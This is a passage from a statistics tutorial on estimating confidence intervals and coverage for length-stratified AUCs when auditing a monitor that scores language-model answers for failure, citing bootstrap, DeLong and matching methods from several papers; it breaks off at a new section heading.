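Machine-learning researchers also average separate AUCs when they cross-validate a model. They divide the data into V parts, called folds, train the model on all folds but one, and compute its AUC on the fold they left out. They repeat this for every fold and average the V AUCs. Like a pooled within-stratum AUC, this average uses only pairs within a group, here a fold. It gives each fold equal weight.

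LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015), in *Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates*, derive a standard error for it. The obvious alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on many resampled datasets and so requires training all the models again each time. LeDell and colleagues use the influence function instead, which describes how much each case moves the estimate. For a failure it is

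$$\frac{F_i-A}{\text{share of failures in the sample}},$$

and for a non-failure it is $G_j-A$ divided by the share of non-failures. The placement values and the AUC come from the case's own fold. The mean of the squared influence values, divided by the number of cases, estimates the variance. With a single fold, this is DeLong's formula, except that it divides by m and n where DeLong divides by m − 1 and n − 1.

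Folds differ from length strata in two ways. Researchers assign cases to folds at random, so the true AUCs should be nearly equal and the choice of weights hardly affects the pooled AUC. The fold AUCs are also not strictly independent, because any two training sets share cases when there are more than two folds. LeDell and colleagues prove that this dependence becomes negligible in large samples if the fitted models converge to a fixed scoring function as the data grow.

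Influence values are also useful when answers are not independent. LeDell and colleagues extend their method to data with several observations per patient. An auditor with several answers per question can apply the same idea by calculating each answer's contribution to the pooled AUC, as in the table of six cases, and adding up the contributions within each question before squaring the sums. This accounts for answers to the same question that fail together, even if they are in different strata. It requires many separate questions, because the question is now the unit of observation.

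All these standard errors take the monitor's scoring rule as fixed. If the monitor is a classifier trained on labeled examples, training on other examples would have produced a different monitor, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty. Kampf and colleagues measured the effect in simulations, using logistic regression models with 100 predictors, 800 training cases and 200 test cases. DeLong's 95% interval contained the fitted model's true AUC in 94.6% of the simulations, but in only 68.4% did it contain the AUC that the correct coefficients would have achieved.

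## Do the intervals stay accurate when failures are few?

The 95% intervals calculated so far are approximations that work best in large samples, and the audit's shortest stratum has only five failures. This does little harm to the pair-weighted AUC, because that stratum has just 4.8% of the weight. Weighting by the deployment mix of answers raises that stratum's weight to 40%. The interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value over repeated samples, can then be as low as 70%, as a case at the end of this section shows.

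### Bootstrapping the pooled AUC

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with repeated sampling. It treats the audited cases as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from them, and records how much the pooled AUC changes:

1. In each stratum, draw $m_k$ failures with replacement from the stratum's failures, and $n_k$ non-failures with replacement from its non-failures.
2. Compute the AUC in each stratum and average the results with the chosen weights.
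3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 pooled AUCs. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

The "stratified" bootstrap that AUC software often offers resamples the two classes separately but ignores any other strata. The term has this meaning in *Compute the confidence interval of the AUC*, a manual page for the R package pROC. Garland and Berger (2026) use the same scheme in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, for scores that predict errors in machine translation. An auditor has to split the cases by both label and stratum before resampling.

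pROC uses 2,000 resamples by default. Its developers find that this gives a good estimate of only the first significant digit, and they recommend 10,000 for the second.

The interval's width depends largely on the size of the smaller class. In Garland and Berger's English–German data, one quality score has an AUC of 0.833 ± 0.061 for a system with 398 faulty segments and 62 correct ones. For a Chinese–English system with 799 faulty and 378 correct segments, another score has an AUC of 0.721 ± 0.032. Garland and Berger suggest having at least about 50 cases per class. In the constructed audit, only the longest stratum has that many failures, although the pooled AUC uses all 160.

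A more elaborate version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, adjusts the percentiles for the share of resampled AUCs that fall below the original estimate and for skew in the influence of single cases. If 54% of the resampled AUCs fall below the estimate and there is no skew, the interval runs from the 3.9th to the 98.5th percentile instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

### What to resample

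The resampling should imitate how the auditor collected the data.

| How the auditor collected the answers | What to resample | Failure counts per stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled set numbers of failures and non-failures in each stratum | Failures and non-failures separately in each stratum | Fixed |
| Took set numbers of answers from each stratum, then labeled them | All answers in a stratum together | Vary |
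| Took one random sample and cut it into quarters by length | The whole sample, with new boundaries each time | Vary |
| Chose prompts, then took several answers to each | Whole prompts | Vary |

The interval includes the uncertainty in the pair, van Elteren and failure weights only if the counts can vary. Holding the counts fixed is right if the auditor wants to describe only this audit's mix of failures.

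The third row applies to the constructed audit if the strata are meant to represent quarters of all answers, ordered by length. Another 800 answers would have slightly different quartiles. The number of answers below a fixed length boundary at the first quartile varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 12. Keeping the boundaries fixed across resamples ignores this variation. If the auditor set the boundaries in advance, say at 100, 200 and 400 words, they should stay fixed. Any rule that used the data to merge strata also has to run again in each resample.

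Resampling works badly when strata are very narrow. A resample contains many duplicate answers, which end up next to each other when the answers are sorted by length. If each stratum held two answers, some strata would contain the same answer twice, leaving no pair to compare.

If the numbers of failures and successes vary between resamples, a resample of a sparse stratum can miss all the failures. In a stratum of 200 answers, this happens about 37% of the time when there is one failure, 13% when there are two, 5% when there are three, and 0.6% when there are five. With pair or failure weights, the stratum then gets zero weight and the pooled AUC comes from the other strata, but with equal or target-population weights, the pooled AUC is undefined. For single AUCs, pROC discards such resamples with a warning and suggests fixed class counts for unbalanced data. An auditor with sparse strata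 can also fix the class counts, then use a formula to add the variance from random weights.

### Several answers to the same prompt

If an audit has four answers to each of 200 prompts, answers to the same prompt are not independent, so each resample should draw 200 prompts with replacement and keep all four answers to each, even when they lie in different length strata. A resample is more likely to miss every failure in a sparse stratum when several of them come from one prompt. If all three failures in a stratum are answers to one prompt, 37% of the resamples contain none of them.

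Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured the harm from ignoring such groups. The study covers metrics such as recall (the share of true cases that a classifier finds) rather than the AUC, but the grouping problem is the same. Anglin simulated 2,000 people who each wrote 60 texts. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. Each simulated study sampled 5 to 50 people.

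With about 30 texts per person, an interval that treated the texts as independent had a coverage of only about 65%. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap of single texts had about 92%. A standard formula for grouped samples explains both figures. If results from the same group have correlation ρ and each group has B members, the variance is larger than for independent cases by the factor

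$$1+\rho(B-1).$$

With ρ = 0.11, the true standard error is 2.05 times the calculated one for 30 texts and 1.10 times for three. Intervals too narrow by these factors would cover the true value 66% and 92% of the time. In an audit with four answers per prompt, if the answers' contributions to the pooled AUC had the same correlation, the standard error would rise from 0.0286 to 0.033, and the pair-weighted interval would be 0.550 to 0.679.

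Anglin compared two fixes. The cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all their texts. The hierarchical bootstrap resamples people, then texts within each person. Both versions added one artificial person with one success and one failure to stabilize small samples. With three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary. With 30 texts per person and 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. An audit with many prompts and a few answers to each is closer to the first case, while an audit of 20 long agent tasks with dozens of labeled steps in each is closer to the second.

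The grouping matters less if the auditor draws answers at random from a log without choosing prompts first. When Anglin sampled texts this way, with an average of 2.6 per person, about 95% of the unadjusted intervals contained the true value.

### Resampling a handful of failures

Suppose the five failures in the shortest stratum have placement values of 0.38, 0.70, 0.92, 1 and 1, which average 0.80. In 33% of the resamples, the failure at 0.38 doesn't appear. No resample can contain a failure that the monitor ranked lower than the one at 0.38, although the population may have many.

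The bootstrap also understates the variance. Drawing m values with replacement gives their mean a variance equal to the average squared distance from the mean, divided by m. DeLong's formula divides the sum of squared distances by m − 1 where the bootstrap divides by m, so the failures' part of the bootstrap variance is too small by the factor

$$\frac{m-1}{m}.$$

For the five placement values above, the bootstrap standard error is 0.106, while the failures' part of DeLong's formula gives 0.118. With two failures, the bootstrap variance is half what it should be. With one failure it is zero, because every resample contains the same failure.

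In the audit, this bias lowers the pooled standard error by about 1.5% with pair weights, 7% with equal weights and 9% with the deployment mix. Drawing m − 1 failures and n − 1 non-failures in each stratum removes the bias, except in strata with only one failure.

Some variance formulas have a similar bias. *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) attributes part of the low coverage of Hanley–McNeil intervals to dividing by mn, and uses (m − 1)(n − 1) instead. That divisor would raise the standard error in the shortest stratum from 0.120 to 0.135.

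Even an unbiased variance estimate is unreliable when it comes from five failures, and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't allow for this. A multiplier from the t distribution does. Let $u_j$ be the part of the pooled variance that comes from one group, meaning the failures or the non-failures in one stratum, and let $d_j$ be the size of that group minus one. Satterthwaite's approximation gives the degrees of freedom as

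$$\nu=\frac{\left(\sum_j u_j\right)^2}{\sum_j u_j^2/d_j}.$$

| Weights | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Usual interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | about 200 | 1.97 | 0.558 to 0.671 | 0.558 to 0.671 |
| Equal | 11 | 2.20 | 0.598 to 0.752 | 0.588 to 0.762 |
| Deployment mix of answers | 7 | 2.37 | 0.608 to 0.822 | 0.586 to 0.844 |

If the approximation holds, the usual intervals cover the true value about 95%, 92% and 91% of the time. With the deployment mix, an audit of 800 answers and 160 failures gives about as much information about the precision of its estimate as a sample of eight would.

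None of these intervals accounts for labeling errors, and Garland and Berger note the same limitation in theirs. In this stratum, one wrong label among the five failures would affect a fifth of the placement values.

### Strata with an AUC of 1

If all five failures in the shortest stratum score above all 195 non-failures, DeLong's formula, the Hanley–McNeil formula and the bootstrap all give a variance of zero. The bootstrap does so because every resample also has an AUC of 1. pROC prints a warning in this case, and its documentation page *Compute the confidence interval of a ROC curve* describes the zero-width interval as misleading. Code that pools strata may print no warning, because the other strata still give the pooled AUC a positive variance.

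A good monitor often separates failures from non-failures perfectly in a small stratum. Under the exponential score distributions that Hanley and McNeil assumed, this would happen in about 23% of audits with five failures and 195 non-failures if the true AUC were 0.95, and in 5% if it were 0.90. It would happen 2.5% of the time if the true AUC were 0.88, so 0.88 is a reasonable lower confidence limit under this model. Without assuming score distributions, five out of five shows only that a random failure outranks all 195 of these non-failures at least 48% of the time.

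In Anglin's tests of a classifier with a true recall of 0.95 and ten positive cases, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true recall 38% of the time, and the usual normal interval 40%. A sample of ten contains no misses 60% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and both intervals shrink to the single value 1, which accounts for nearly all of the lost coverage. The BCa interval did better but still had problems with fewer than 75 cases. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling kept coverage at about 95% or more. Anglin tested this adjustment for proportions and for F1, which combines recall with precision, but not for AUCs.

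*A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* describes a different fix for a medical marker that perfectly separated 26 patients from 41 controls. The researchers replaced the highest control value with the lowest patient value so that they could compute an interval. They call the change conservative, but it isn't conservative enough for the audit's shortest stratum. Creating one tie there gives an AUC of 0.9995 with a standard error of 0.0007. Even on the logit scale, the interval would start at 0.992, which is more precise than five failures can justify.

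A better stopgap is to use the null variance from the van Elteren test for the perfectly separated stratum. This makes the standard error in the shortest stratum 0.131 instead of zero.

| Weights | Pooled AUC if the shortest stratum has an AUC of 1 | Interval with zero variance there | Interval with the null variance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.624 | 0.569 to 0.679 | 0.568 to 0.681 |
| Equal | 0.725 | 0.675 to 0.775 | 0.644 to 0.806 |
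| Deployment mix of answers | 0.795 | 0.744 to 0.846 | 0.680 to 0.910 |

With the deployment mix, the zero-variance interval is less than half as wide as the one for the original data, although 40% of the weight is still on five failures. The t multiplier wouldn't correct this, because a stratum with zero estimated variance drops out of Satterthwaite's formula and the degrees of freedom go up.

An AUC's variance can exceed the null variance, as in the earlier example of five scattered failures. An auditor can therefore use the larger of DeLong's variance and the null variance in every sparse stratum. This also keeps the variance from jumping when a stratum's AUC moves from 0.99 to 1.

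### The logit interval

An interval of the form "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" is symmetric, but an AUC near 1 has more room for error below than above. The logit transformation, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$, stretches the range from 0 to 1 into the whole number line. The auditor calculates the interval on that scale,

$$\log\frac{\hat A}{1-\hat A}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\text{SE}}{\hat A(1-\hat A)},$$

and converts both ends back with $1/(1+e^{-x})$. For the audit's pair-weighted AUC, the center is 0.466 and the standard error on the new scale is 0.121, so the limits are 0.230 and 0.703. Converted back, the interval is 0.557 to 0.669, almost the same as the original 0.558 to 0.671. The difference is larger for Sudjianto and Liu's six cases, where the impossible interval of 0.58 to 1.20 becomes 0.26 to 0.99.

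The logit transformation should be applied to the pooled AUC, not to each stratum's AUC. Averaging the strata's logits and converting back doesn't give the average AUC, and strata with extreme AUCs can dominate the result. If the shortest stratum had an AUC of 0.99 and the others stayed the same, the equal-weighted AUC would be 0.72, but the average of the logits would convert back to 0.83. If a stratum had an AUC of 1, its logit would be infinite and the average wouldn't exist. The pooled AUC reaches 1 only if every stratum with positive weight has an AUC of 1.

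### Coverage in studies of single AUCs

Statisticians measure coverage by simulating many samples from a population with a known AUC. The table gives the coverage of DeLong's untransformed 95% interval for normally distributed scores. The row with 20 cases per class comes from *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014), and the other rows come from Kampf and colleagues. Both studies used 10,000 samples per setting.

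| Cases in each class | True AUC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 90.3% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 79.1% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 95.0% |

Coverage is worst when the sample is small and the AUC is high. A sample that happens to separate the classes unusually well gives an estimate that is too high and a standard error that is too small, so the interval can lie entirely above the true AUC. In Cleves's simulations, the standard errors in small samples also tended to be too small on average, more so as the classes moved further apart. Newer methods also have this problem. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* compares three intervals, one of them based on permutation, with 15 or 30 cases per group. All three had reasonable coverage near an AUC of 0.5, but each fell below the nominal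 level at some point as the AUC rose.

The logit interval did much better in the simulations by Kottas and colleagues. Its coverage was at most 96% with 20 cases per class and about 95% with 50 or 100, for true AUCs from 0.7 to 0.9. With 20 cases per class and a true AUC of 0.9, it was undefined in 14 of the 10,000 samples because the observed AUC was 1. Kottas and colleagues also report that Qin and Hotilovac (2008) compared nine nonparametric intervals, favored the logit interval and one based on empirical likelihood, and advised against the untransformed one. Cho and colleagues mention an exact method by Obuchowski and Lieber (2002) for estimated AUCs close to 1.

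Most of these simulations used classes of equal size, unlike an audit in which failures are rare. Kottas and colleagues also tried one case for every nine controls, giving totals of 4, 10 or 20 cases. The logit interval's coverage fell slightly below 95%. Median coverage for the interval they proposed, which needs only the AUC and the total sample size, fell to 76%. Its variance formula assumes classes of equal size. For the audit's shortest stratum, it gives a standard error of 0.033, about a quarter of the 0.120 from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

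Modeling the sampling more realistically doesn't guarantee better coverage either. In a simulation with random class counts, 20 test cases and ten predictors, the interval that Kampf and colleagues designed for random counts covered the true AUC 73% of the time, while DeLong's interval covered it 92% of the time. With 200 test cases, their coverage was nearly equal, at 93.7% for Kampf's interval and 94.6% for DeLong's.

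Large samples don't always fix low coverage when an AUC is weighted. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* studies a reweighted AUC for models that predict where species live. In four scenarios with samples of 30, the percentile intervals for this AUC had coverage between 73% and 93%. With samples of 10,000, coverage was still only about 70% in two of the four. Coverage this low in such large samples is usually caused by bias in the estimate, which affects coverage more as the interval narrows.

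### Simulating the audit's own counts

Results for single AUCs don't translate directly to a pooled one, because the weights determine how much a sparse stratum matters. An auditor can check coverage with a simulation that uses the audit's own strata, counts and weights:

1. Choose a true AUC for each stratum and calculate the true pooled AUC from the weights.
2. In stratum k, draw $n_k$ non-failure scores from a standard normal distribution, and $m_k$ failure scores from a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A_k)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the audit's four AUCs, the means are 1.19, 0.74, 0.54 and 0.18.
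3. Calculate each candidate interval and record whether it contains the true pooled AUC.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The estimated coverage is then accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

If the monitor gives ratings from 1 to 5, the simulation should cut the scores into five categories. If the audit has several answers per prompt, simulated answers to the same prompt should share part of their score and part of their tendency to fail. The auditor should also try less convenient score distributions and higher AUCs, which make perfect separation more likely.

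One inconvenient case is simple enough to calculate directly. Suppose that in the shortest stratum, the monitor ranks 80% of failures above every non-failure and misses the other 20% completely, ranking them below every non-failure. The true AUC is still 0.80, but 33% of samples with five failures contain only the kind that the monitor detects. The stratum then has an observed AUC of 1 and an estimated variance of zero. Treating the other three strata's AUCs as normally distributed, with the standard errors calculated earlier, gives these coverages for the untransformed 95% interval:

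| Weights | DeLong's variance in the shortest stratum | Null variance there when the observed AUC is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 95% | 95% |
| Equal | 82% | 95% |
| Deployment mix of answers | 70% | 96% |

With pair weights, the auditor can therefore use the logit interval without worrying much about the five failures. With equal or deployment weights, the auditor needs to use the larger of the two variances in the shortest stratum, and a t multiplier is a sensible addition. The auditor should run the simulation with a range of plausible AUCs before seeing the monitor's scores, so that the scores can't influence the choice of interval.

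## How many strata should there be, and what if some contain no failures?

The constructed audit has four strata to make it easy to follow, but a real audit of 800 answers would need more. Each quarter still mixes answers of quite different lengths, so a monitor that measures only length can rank failures above non-failures within it. Narrower strata remove more of this effect, but they hold fewer cases, and some will have no AUC because they contain only failures or only non-failures. Up to a point, narrowing the strata loses little precision. How narrow they can be depends more on how much failures and non-failures overlap in length.

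### Length differences inside a stratum

Suppose a stratum has an average failure rate of p, and the rate rises in a straight line by d from its shortest answer to its longest. Failures then tend to be longer than non-failures, and length alone has an AUC of

$$\frac12+\frac{d}{12\,p(1-p)}.$$

The audit's four failure rates fit a curve that rises with answer length from 0% for the shortest answer, through 5%, 10% and 30% at the three boundaries between strata, to 70% for the longest. If failures follow that curve, length alone has AUCs of 0.67, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63 in the four strata. Their pair-weighted average is 0.616, compared with 0.615 for the monitor. Length differences within the strata could therefore account for the whole pooled AUC, even though it is highly significant by the van Elteren test. The pooled AUC can't show whether the monitor measures anything besides length, but the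 AUCs within strata suggest that it does, because the monitor does better than length among short answers and worse among long ones.

With pair weights and K strata of equal size, the leftover signal is $D/\big(12\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\big)$, where D is the rise in the failure rate from the shortest answer to the longest. The sum grows roughly in proportion to K, so doubling K roughly halves the leftover signal.

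Published results fit this rule only loosely, because real failure rates don't rise in straight lines and the figures here are averages over many datasets. Within the ten bins of Braun and colleagues, length's AUC was still 2.4 points above chance, where the rule predicts about 1.9. *UMAS* (2026), which tests an uncertainty score for systems of several language models, used length quartiles. Length's AUC fell from 16.3 points above chance to 6.0, where the rule predicts 4.1. With the same quartiles, the uncertainty score's AUC fell from 74.5% to 69.3%, and length may still account for some of its remaining advantage over chance.

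### The cost in precision

The null variance of a single stratum shows what stratifying costs. Suppose each of K strata has N/K cases, of which m/K are failures and n/K are non-failures. Each stratum's AUC then has the null variance

$$\frac{N/K+1}{12\,(m/K)(n/K)}=\frac{K(N+K)}{12\,mn}.$$

Averaging K independent AUCs with equal weights divides this by K, so the pooled AUC has the null variance

$$\frac{N+K}{12\,mn}.$$

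If the failures are spread evenly across strata, stratifying barely increases the variance. With 800 cases, going from K = 1 (no stratification) to K = 4 raises the numerator from 801 to 804, an increase of 0.4%. Even 40 strata would raise the variance by only 5%.

Failures are spread unevenly across the strata in the constructed audit, and the null variance is about 28% higher with four strata (0.00083) than without them (0.00065). For large strata of equal size, stratifying multiplies the variance by about $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the failure labels that the strata explain. A stronger baseline explains more of that variance, so holding it fixed loses more precision. In the audit, the labels have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 overall and 0.126 on average within strata, so $R^2$ is 21% and the factor is 1.27.

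Another drawback of very narrow strata is that some contain no failures by chance. The next table gives approximate values for the audit with different numbers of strata, assuming the failure curve above. The last column is the probability that a monitor that measures only length would pass a one-sided van Elteren test at the 5% level.

| Strata | Answers in each | AUC of length alone | Null standard error | Length alone passes the test |
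|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.616 | 0.029 | 99% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.560 | 0.029 | 65% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.525 | 0.030 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.513 | 0.031 | 11% |
| 80 | 10 | 0.507 | 0.032 | 7% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.502 | 0.051 | 5% |

Increasing the number of strata from 4 to 80 raises the standard error by about 12% and removes nearly all of the leftover signal. Dividing further into pairs of neighboring answers gains little, and would leave about 39% of the failures paired with another failure. For an audit like this one, 40 to 80 strata are reasonable.

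Strata of ten answers need pair or van Elteren weights, and the ratio method or label shuffling in place of DeLong's variance formula.

The AUC of one small stratum is too imprecise to be much use on its own. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares two hallucination detectors by response length. For the 31 responses in the longest tenth, their AUCs are 0.865 ± 0.080 and 0.803 ± 0.106, and the paper calls the difference unresolvable. An auditor can compare responses within narrow strata but report AUCs for wider groups, for example by pooling the 20 narrow strata in each quarter of the length range into one AUC.

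### Strata with only one label

With pair or van Elteren weights, a stratum where all or none of the answers failed can drop out of the calculation unnoticed. The pooled AUC then applies only to the answer lengths at which both labels occur. With target-population weights, losing a stratum can change the result considerably. If the audit's shortest quarter had no failures, the AUC for the deployment mix of answers would fall from 0.715 to 0.658, because that quarter's 40% of the weight would shift to the other three strata.

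The information the auditor loses depends on which label is missing from the stratum. If none of 200 short answers failed, their failure rate is probably below 1.5%, so the monitor has few failures to catch there, but the AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise among those answers. If all the very long answers failed, the evaluation leaves out real failures, although a simple length cutoff would catch them.

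The auditor should therefore report the share of failures that have at least one non-failure in their stratum, and the share of non-failures that have at least one failure in theirs. Recomputing the overall AUC on these retained cases also helps, because otherwise a change caused by the excluded data could look like an effect of comparing within strata. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) does this for scores that separate correct from incorrect repetitions of physical exercises. Of 60 combinations of person and exercise, 51 had both labels, seven had no repetitions, and two had only incorrect ones. The paper computes the within-person AUC on the 1,026 repetitions in the 51 combinations with both labels and recomputes the pooled AUC on the same repetitions.

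Failures can also be retained but have little influence on the combined estimate. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language models that interpret chest X-rays, reports hallucination rates for five length groups. From shortest to longest, they are 59.1%, 34.6%, 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. Both labels occur in every group, so an auditor would retain all the hallucinations. But if the groups are equal in size, the two longest contain 53% of the hallucinations and would get only 12% of the pair weight. The report should give the weights next to the retained shares.

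### The length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, combine stratification with regression. They study whether a model's attention patterns, which determine how it draws on other tokens in the text, differ between true and hallucinated responses. Their length-controlled AUROC (another abbreviation for the AUC) works as follows:

1. Sort the responses by token count, leaving out the prompt, and cut them into B bins of equal size.
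2. Use the smallest B for which every bin has at least 25 positive/negative pairs, no bin is degenerate, and the rank correlation between score and length is between −0.10 and 0.10 in every bin.
3. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and replace each score by its distance above or below the line.
4. Compute the AUC of these residuals in each bin and average the results with pair weights.

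Controlling for length lowered AUCs by up to 0.28. The ranking of the features stayed fairly stable when Dahlem and colleagues varied the number of bins and the correlation limit. For most settings, the mean Kendall correlation between rankings was above 0.75, so on average at least 87% of feature pairs kept their order.

The minimum of 25 pairs is a weak safeguard. A bin with one failure and 25 non-failures meets it, but the AUC of that bin has a null standard error of 0.30.

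A more serious problem is that the correlation limit depends on the monitor's own scores, so two monitors can get different bins, just as they can get different inverse-variance weights. A monitor can also break the limit by chance. In a bin of 200 responses, the rank correlation of two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.07, so a score with no relation to length inside the audit's four strata would break the limit in at least one of them about half the time. With eight strata of 100, it would do so about 95% of the time, so adding bins can make the rule harder to satisfy. A good monitor is even more likely to break the limit, because its scores correlate with length wherever failures are longer.

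The regression removes straight-line trends within a bin, which is useful when bins are wide. It also removes a little real signal, because the line partly follows the difference between failures and non-failures. In the audit's longest quarter, this would shrink the gap between the two groups' average scores by about 5%. Like aligned ranks, the residuals depend on the scale of the scores.

Dahlem and colleagues note that length alone has an AUC of about 0.50 after this regression, by construction. Length predicts itself perfectly, so every residual is zero and every pair is a tie. The same would happen with a single bin containing all the responses, so this result can't show that the control works for other scores.

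They warn that hallucinated and other responses overlap little in length on HaluEval, one of their three hallucination benchmarks, where length alone has an AUC of 0.96. The share of hallucinated responses ranges from a few percent in one length quartile to about 99% in another, so most of the useful comparisons come from the middle of the length range. They advise treating the HaluEval results as the most confounded of the three. The correlation between length and hallucination is 0.70, so length explains at least 49% of the variance in the labels, and narrow strata would roughly double the null variance.

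That warning applies to their best results. The highest length-controlled AUC in their main comparison is 0.84, for an attention feature of the small model Pythia-160M on HaluEval. The same feature has an AUC of 0.57 on TruthfulQA and 0.59 on MedHallu, where length and hallucination are much less closely related. All these AUCs use whichever direction of the score fits the labels better, which biases weak results upward.

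### Matching and exact-length pairs

Some researchers use the bins to build a matched sample instead of averaging AUCs over them. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tests scores that should be higher for anomalous inputs, such as spam or toxic messages, than for normal ones. Saghir draws equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs from each token-length bin that contains both, computes one AUC over the whole matched sample, and averages the result over five random draws. Matching lowered one score's AUC on spam from 0.919 to 0.530.

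The table shows how the results for Saghir's main score, a distance computed from a model's internal states, change with the number of bins. The lengths and retained shares are for ten bins.

| Dataset | Anomalous/normal mean length, before matching | After matching | Inputs retained | AUC with 5 to 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2.29 | 0.96 | 65% | 0.420 to 0.441 |
| Jailbreak | 3.27 | 1.03 | 43% | 0.838 to 0.850 |
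| HateSpeech | 1.00 | 0.95 | 91% | 0.392 to 0.411 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.98 | 30% | 0.834 to 0.852 |

Changing the bins changes the AUC by at most 0.021, so the choice of bins matters little for this score. But every setting leaves out inputs whose lengths have no counterpart in the other class, so the stable AUC doesn't show how well the score works on those inputs. Saghir therefore limits the spam result to the range of lengths that the two classes share. On another dataset, WildGuard, only 14 of 200 inputs per class remained after matching, and the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.376 to 0.801.

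Saghir's classes were about equal in size before matching, so the retained share mostly reflects overlap in length. That share would be misleading for the constructed audit, where equal draws from each quarter would keep all 160 failures but only 160 of the 640 non-failures, or 40% of the answers, even though both labels occur in every quarter. Within-stratum AUCs can use all 640 non-failures. The matched AUC also includes pairs from different bins. Matching stops length from favoring either class in those pairs, but they are still noisier if the score varies with length, as in the medical example, where merging lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.70.

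In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) study models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and match faithful and hallucinated answers within word-count bins. To check the matching, they compute the AUC of length alone in the matched data for eight combinations of model and dataset. It ranges from 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity reaches 0.81 to 0.91. No regression forces the AUC of length to 0.5 here, so the result tests whether the matching worked.

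The check is imprecise, though. The smallest matched sample has 746 answers. If half of them are hallucinated, the null standard error is 0.021, so an AUC of 0.530 is compatible with both no leftover signal and a leftover of several points. In the constructed audit, a test of length alone in 80 strata would have a standard error of 0.032, far too large to detect the expected leftover of 0.007. It is better to measure the leftover in a few wide strata, where it is large, and scale it down. If length has an AUC of 0.616 in four strata, its AUC in 80 strata should be roughly 0.506.

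Comparing only answers of identical length removes any length difference left within strata. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *VLM-UQBench* for vision-language models that answer questions about photographs taken by blind people. Each score should be higher for poor images than for clean ones. They compute its AUC over pairs of answers with the same number of words, compute it again after removing a length trend, and keep the lower value. They fit the trend only on answers to clean images, so it can't absorb the difference between poor and clean images.

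With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best score based on sampled answers has an AUC of 0.73 for poor images before length control and 0.51 after it, but the second figure depends heavily on how length is controlled. The 0.51 uses lengths measured after cutting answers off at 20 tokens, a limit that 95% of the answers about poor images reached. The AUC is 0.66 with the full length of each answer, and 0.73 with only the lengths shared by at least five clean and five poor-image answers. Answers with the same length after a cutoff can have been very different before it, and exact matching leaves some lengths with very few pairs.

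Answer length is also informative here. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 46% of the poor images and 2% of the clean ones, and Wang and colleagues note that a refusal can express uncertainty. The lower AUC therefore measures what the score adds to answer length, not whether the model reacts to poor images.

### Setting and merging strata without the monitor's scores

The auditor can settle all of the following before computing any monitor AUC:

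1. Sort the answers by the baseline score and cut them into strata of 10 to 20, keeping equal values together. Use narrower strata where the failure rate rises fastest. In the constructed audit, the longest quarter accounts for 57% of the total rise.
2. Set a maximum width, for example that the longest answer in a stratum may have at most 10% more words than the shortest. Split any stratum that is wider.
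3. If a stratum has only one label, merge it with the neighbor closest in length, provided that the result stays within the maximum width. Otherwise leave it out and count its failures and non-failures as lost.
4. Measure the AUC of the baseline score in a few wide strata and estimate the leftover for the final number. If it is more than about a quarter of the pooled standard error, use more strata.
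5. Plan to repeat the analysis with half and twice as many strata, and report all three results with the share of failures retained in each.

The merging rule uses the failure labels but not the monitor's scores, so it can't favor one monitor over another. However, the error bound of Chen and colleagues no longer applies, because it allows bins to depend on the lengths but not on the labels. To keep the bound, the auditor can use the failure rates from an earlier audit to choose the strata, then leave out any that contain only one label.

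Some datasets allow no useful strata. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares scores within five length groups on one dataset but can't do so on LongWiki, where 99.45% of the valid responses from Llama 2 13B stop at the limit of 256 tokens. Recorded length barely varies there, so it can hardly explain a monitor's AUC. However, a monitor's scores could still depend on how long each response would have been without the limit, which is unknown.

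## How is a monitor compared with a baseline within strata?

Beating chance within strata is weak evidence of a monitor's value if a score that is easier to compute also does so. To compare a monitor with a baseline, the auditor subtracts one pooled within-stratum AUC from the other and finds the standard error of the difference. What the difference means depends on whether the baseline or another variable defines the strata.

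### When the baseline defines the strata

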